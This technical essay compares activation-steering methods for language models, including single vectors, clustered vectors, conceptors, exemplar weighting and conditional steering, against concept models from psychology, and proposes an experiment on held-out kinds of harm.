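In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each of 250 questions in a set, Braun recorded the activations with each answer filled in and subtracted one from the other. Braun used the average difference as the steering vector. Steering worked on average, but for many behaviours it pushed the model in the opposite direction to the one intended on some questions.

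Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions when the training examples had two properties. The individual activation differences had a high average cosine similarity with the steering vector (directional agreement), and the two groups of activations were far apart along that vector relative to the spread within each group.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures on six models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how fast a model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. The best predictor was

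signal-to-noise ratio = squared distance between the two averages ÷ (variance of the examples + variance of the contrast set)

where the variance is the average squared distance of a group's activations from their own average. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models. It remained 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer. The number of dimensions that the differences occupied was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39.

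To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. This suggests that steering works when the right direction can be estimated from the examples. But the artificial data always contained exactly one right direction, and it is still unknown whether harm has one.

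A high ratio can also come from narrow examples. In the invented table of six texts, the squared distance between the averages is 25 and the variances are 16.7 and 1.3, which gives a ratio of 1.4. If the engineer had instead collected three copies of the insult, the ratio would be 37.5, even though the insult direction misses the weapon instructions.

Low directional agreement is also ambiguous. If two pairs of texts have the differences (1, 5) and (1, −5), where the second coordinate is only the topic, their average, (1, 0), is the right vector, but its cosine similarity with each difference is 0.20. If the differences are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1) because the pairs show two unrelated kinds of harm, the agreement is higher, at 0.71, but the average fits neither kind well. Braun concludes that vectors are unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents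 a behaviour, which may be true, but ordinary noise could produce the same correlation.

### Overlapping concepts

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some unreliability may remain even with perfect examples. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than d concepts in that space, some of their directions must overlap, so a push along one concept also moves others.

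Overlap also makes it impossible to tell from a change in activations which concepts changed. Suppose a two-dimensional space represents politeness as (1, 0), formality as (0, 1) and legal style as (0.6, 0.8). A move of (0.6, 0.8) could be an increase of one unit in legal style, or of 0.6 units in politeness and 0.8 in formality.

In the hypothesis, each prompt has its own cylinder, whose axis runs from the model's ordinary output to a fluent output that expresses the target concept. A steering vector computed from other prompts usually deviates from this axis. Depending on its direction around the axis, the deviation can make the concept appear sooner, delay it or suppress it. Engineers can estimate the size of the deviation, but they can't reliably predict whether it will help, because the mixture of concepts is hidden.

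Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in two small models. When they reduced the deviation, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. Among prompts that received the same vector, the similarity of two prompts' axes had almost no relation to whether the concept appeared at similar strengths (correlation −0.034).

The geometric argument proves that some overlap is unavoidable, but the overlap may be small, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. We would also expect a near-zero correlation if the strength at which a concept first appears is hard to measure precisely. Still, the hypothesis is compatible with the signal-to-noise ratio's success at predicting averages over many questions, since a behaviour can be steerable on average even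 when the effect of steering on the next prompt is hard to predict.

### Steering methods as models of concepts

Each way of steering makes an assumption about how the instances of a concept are related.

| Steering method | Corresponding model of concepts | Push that an activation receives |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | One prototype | The same for every activation |
| Several clustered vectors | Several prototypes | The vector of the best-matching cluster |
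| A region | A prototype with its spread | Towards the directions in which the examples vary |
| Stored examples | Exemplar model | A mixture that favours the most similar examples |
| A vector with a condition | Classical model | The same for every activation that meets the condition, and none for the rest |

A method can use several vectors without having several prototypes. The ensemble of nine bias vectors averages them into a single vector, and the directions in a refusal cone all have the same effect.

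### Several vectors

A simple way to look for several prototypes is to check whether the examples fall into groups. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes a direction from each of five pairs of instructions and compares them. If some directions agree closely with each other but not with the rest, the method drops the minority group and averages the others. In one comparison, this raised the steerability score by 3.19 and required about 12 extra test runs per concept. Dropping the minority is sensible if it comes from a badly written prompt. But the method still produces a single vector, which leaves out an unusual kind of harm if that is what the minority represents.

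Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, keep all the groups. Their method works on attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, and steers only the heads where a linear probe detects the concept best. At each of these heads, it

1. divides the activations on positive examples into two to six clusters, and those on negative examples into the same number;
2. pairs each negative cluster with one positive cluster, choosing the pairing that makes the resulting vectors as parallel as possible;
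3. selects one of these vectors for each new activation while the model runs.

One version selects the vector of the nearest cluster. The other selects the vector closest in direction to the activation, to preserve what the activation already represents.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can be truthful by answering "I have no comment", so the researchers calculated a score by multiplying the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones. On average over six models, the least-deviation version improved this score by 34.2 per cent and the nearest-cluster version by 28.5 per cent. A single vector at the attention heads improved it by 16.2 per cent, and a single vector at one layer by 10.8 per cent.

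The advantage varies by model. About half of the least-deviation version's average gain came from Gemma 2 2B, whose score rose from 0.28 to 0.57. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, that version scored slightly lower than a single vector at the attention heads.

Results on values were also mixed. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B divide money between itself and a partner, and estimated how strongly its choices avoided unequal payoffs. This estimate rose from 0.09 to 0.56 with the nearest-cluster method and to 0.57 with a single vector at the attention heads. The estimate for concern about total welfare was higher with the nearest-cluster method, at 0.53 compared with 0.46 for the single vector. The nearest-cluster method also raised the share of safe replies to malicious prompts from 74 to 85 per cent, while the two single-vector methods reached 77 and 79 per cent.

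Wang and colleagues suggest that truthfulness has several modes, such as confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single vector tends to push the model into whichever mode it produces most easily. In Llama 2 7B, 37 per cent of answers were refusals without steering, compared with 31 per cent with a single vector at the attention heads and 8 per cent with the least-deviation method. The single vector therefore reduced refusals rather than causing them, though by less than the least-deviation method did.

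The clustering algorithm will divide even a single round cloud of points into as many clusters as requested, so better results with clusters do not prove that truthfulness comes in separate kinds. The pairing step assumes that all the vectors should point roughly the same way. In the invented example, the directions for insults and weapon instructions were at right angles, so this assumption could produce the wrong pairs for a concept as varied as harm.

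### A region

A prototype is a single point, but the instances around it may vary a lot in some ways and very little in others. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, record this variation in a matrix called a conceptor, which describes a set of activations as an ellipsoid. If X contains n example activations as its rows, they compute

R = XᵀX ÷ n and C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

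and replace a new activation h with βCh. Here I is the identity matrix, β is a strength and α, the aperture, controls how much variation the conceptor lets through. R combines the average of the examples with their spread around it.

Along each axis of the ellipsoid, the conceptor multiplies the activation's component by λ ÷ (λ + α⁻²), where λ is the average squared value of the examples along that axis. The larger λ is, the less the component shrinks. If λ is 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and both α and β are 1, the multipliers are 0.9 and 0.2, so an activation at (2, 2) moves to (1.8, 0.4).

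Postmus and Abreu compared conceptors with added vectors on simple word tasks, such as turning "hot" into "cold". Their basic vector was the average activation on examples of the task, without a contrast set. Mean-centring improves this vector by subtracting a background average, which makes it more like a difference in means. The table shows accuracy in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters.

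| Task | Basic vector | Mean-centred vector | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Capital of a country | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

The conceptor outperforms the better vector on every task. But these tasks have clear rules and mostly one right answer, unlike harm or fairness. Postmus and Abreu call for tests on more complex behaviours.

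Conceptors can also be combined with logical operations. An "and" of two conceptors keeps only what both let through. It beat the average of two vectors on three combined tasks, including one that combined antonyms with translation into French. An "or" merges the data that both conceptors were computed from, so an engineer could build a region for harm out of regions for insults, scams and weapon instructions. But the merged region would be an ellipsoid with no gaps, so it would include the space between the three kinds of harm, where there may be no real harms.

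### Stored examples

A fully exemplar-based method would keep every matched pair of texts, each with a negative activation nᵢ and a positive one pᵢ, and favour the pairs most similar to the current activation h:

push = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − nᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−b × distance from h to nᵢ)

If b is 0, every pair counts equally and the push is the difference in means. As b grows, the nearest pair dominates, as it does in the exemplar rule when the penalty for mismatches is large.

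Suppose the engineer pairs the thank-you note at (0, −1) with the insult at (6, −1), and the recipe at (−2, 1) with the weapon instructions at (0, 7). The stored pushes are then (6, 0) and (2, 6). A shopping list at (−2, 0) is closer to the recipe than to the thank-you note. With b = 2, the recipe's pair gets 92 per cent of the weight, and the resulting push of about (2.3, 5.5) moves the list close to the weapon instructions. With b = 0, the push is the average of the two, (4, 3), which moves the list to (2, 3), near the scam.

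The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' nearest-cluster method, which stores averages of clusters instead of single examples. They also tried a version without fixed pairs, which matched each activation separately to its nearest positive and nearest negative cluster. It scored lower than the nearest-cluster method in all six models, by 0.033 on average. Letting the number of clusters vary as well lowered the scores further. So a method may not keep improving as it becomes more like the exemplar model. Gao and colleagues' near-zero correlation is another reason for doubt, because stored examples help only if similar activations need similar pushes.

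### A condition

In conditional steering, a classifier first checks whether an activation meets a condition, and the engineer's vector is added only if it does. With a linear probe w and a threshold t, the rule is

h' = h + αv if w · h > t, and h' = h otherwise

Steering only when an activation meets a condition resembles applying a definition, since every activation that meets the condition gets the same treatment. This could make refusal vectors more selective, as they tend to make a model refuse harmless prompts along with harmful ones. An engineer could add the refusal vector only when a probe detects harmfulness.

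The results of conditional steering would depend heavily on the probe. Tsatsos's probes missed many toxic prompts in OR-Bench and flagged many harmless ones. With probes like these, conditional steering would be much more selective than steering every prompt, but still far from reliable.

Conditional steering is most promising for concepts that depend on a match between two features. No single vector can make a model treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently, but a conditional rule can push towards equal treatment when two people's needs are the same and towards different treatment when they differ. On the bias benchmark BBQ, a rule could apply the push towards "Can't answer" only when the text gives no answer. Both rules require the model to already represent the condition in a form that a probe can detect.

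### Prototypes and exemplars inside language models

Whether any of these methods suits a language model depends partly on how its activations are arranged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared the prototype and exemplar models on Llama 3 70B. They gave Llama descriptions of everyday objects and recorded its activation just before it named each one. They used these activations to try to sort 962 objects into 23 categories that people had assigned, such as animals and food.

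For the prototype rule, they left out one object at a time, averaged the activations of the others in each category and chose the category with the nearest average. For the exemplar rule, they compared the left-out object with every other object and gave much more weight to close neighbours, so an object 0.05 closer than another counted about 150 times as much.

The prototype rule was right 90.9 per cent of the time and the exemplar rule 87.5 per cent. With an earlier version of the categories, the figures were 92.4 and 88.6 per cent. The exemplar rule did worse even though the researchers had chosen the weighting that gave it the best results.

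This result favours single directions, because choosing the nearer of two averages is much like scoring an activation along the line between them. But the rules differ by only about 33 objects out of 962, and the categories are large and distinct, conditions in which Smith, Murray and Minda expected prototypes to do well. Harm is less distinct from neighbouring concepts. The experiment also shows only which rule better recovers human categories from the activations, and doesn't establish whether the model itself uses either rule.

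### Typicality

People also judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 40 language models represent this, using 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments by Eleanor Rosch and others. When an algorithm grouped the items by their activations, the groups matched human categories fairly well, with an average agreement of about 0.55 at each model's best layer (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

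The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with human typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best were worse at typicality than the input layer.

However, the low correlations may partly reflect the choice of comparison, because the word "bird" is not a prototype of a bird. Rosch and Mervis predicted typicality very well by comparing each item with the attributes of the whole category. The equivalent test would measure an item's distance from the average of the other members.

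Models do represent some other matters of degree. Xu and colleagues computed directions between two extremes of a category, such as from an ant to a whale for an animal's size, and used them to rank the category's other members. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. Perhaps a direction can rank harms by how many people they affect more easily than by how typical they are.

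A steered model can also give the right answers without relating concepts to one another as people do. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked people and two Gemma models which of two round objects was more like a third, in either size or kind. Prompting made the models more accurate than adding steering vectors did, but no method reproduced the pattern of human similarity judgments well, especially for size. The researchers suggest that people who judge size are still influenced by kind, whereas a well-prompted model can ignore it.

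### The price of flexibility

More flexible methods need more data. Most of Braun's vectors needed about 100 pairs of activations to reach a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a vector computed from 500 pairs. Six clusters might therefore need around 600 pairs to be equally stable, or fewer if each cluster is more uniform than the whole set. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a conceptor is a matrix with nearly 17 million entries, while a vector has 4,096.

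These methods also have more settings to tune. Wang and colleagues' method requires setting the number of clusters, the number of attention heads, the steering strength and a rule for choosing between vectors. Each additional setting increases the risk of overfitting to one benchmark. For TruthfulQA, they reduced this risk by choosing the settings on four fifths of the test questions and scoring the method on the rest.

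Steering with several vectors also supports weaker conclusions about what the model represents. If one vector works on every kind of harm, including kinds the engineer left out when making it, that is some evidence that the model represents something common to them. That evidence is missing when the engineer needs six vectors, since the kinds of harm may then share only the label "harm".

### An experiment on left-out subtypes

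None of the experiments above compares these methods on a subtype of a value concept that was missing from the training examples. Researchers could do this with several kinds of harm, such as threats, scams, blackmail and weapon instructions, each with matched harmless texts. They would leave out one kind at a time and use the rest to build a single vector, several clustered vectors and a set of stored pairs.

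The researchers could then give the model harmful requests of the missing kind and ask whether each request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did. Subtracting a good representation of harm should change the answer from "Certainly" to "No". For a fair comparison, they would adjust each method's steering strength until all the methods disturbed neutral text equally. They would also repeat the experiment with shuffled labels to see how much a method's flexibility alone can achieve.

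If the model represents an adverse effect on someone's well-being as a single feature, one vector should work about as well as the other methods on a kind of harm left out of the training set. If harms are linked only by overlapping similarities, stored examples should work on blackmail when the training set includes threats, but fail on a kind that resembles nothing in the set. Several vectors that work only on the kinds used to build them would be useful as a catalogue of those harms but would not represent harm in general.

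The same design would work for fairness. Researchers could build each representation from stories about equal shares and rewards for work, leave out stories about need, and ask the model to divide Ana and Ben's £600. If steering towards fairness increased Ben's share because he faced eviction, and not just because the model moved towards an equal split, the representation would have extended to a principle missing from its examples.
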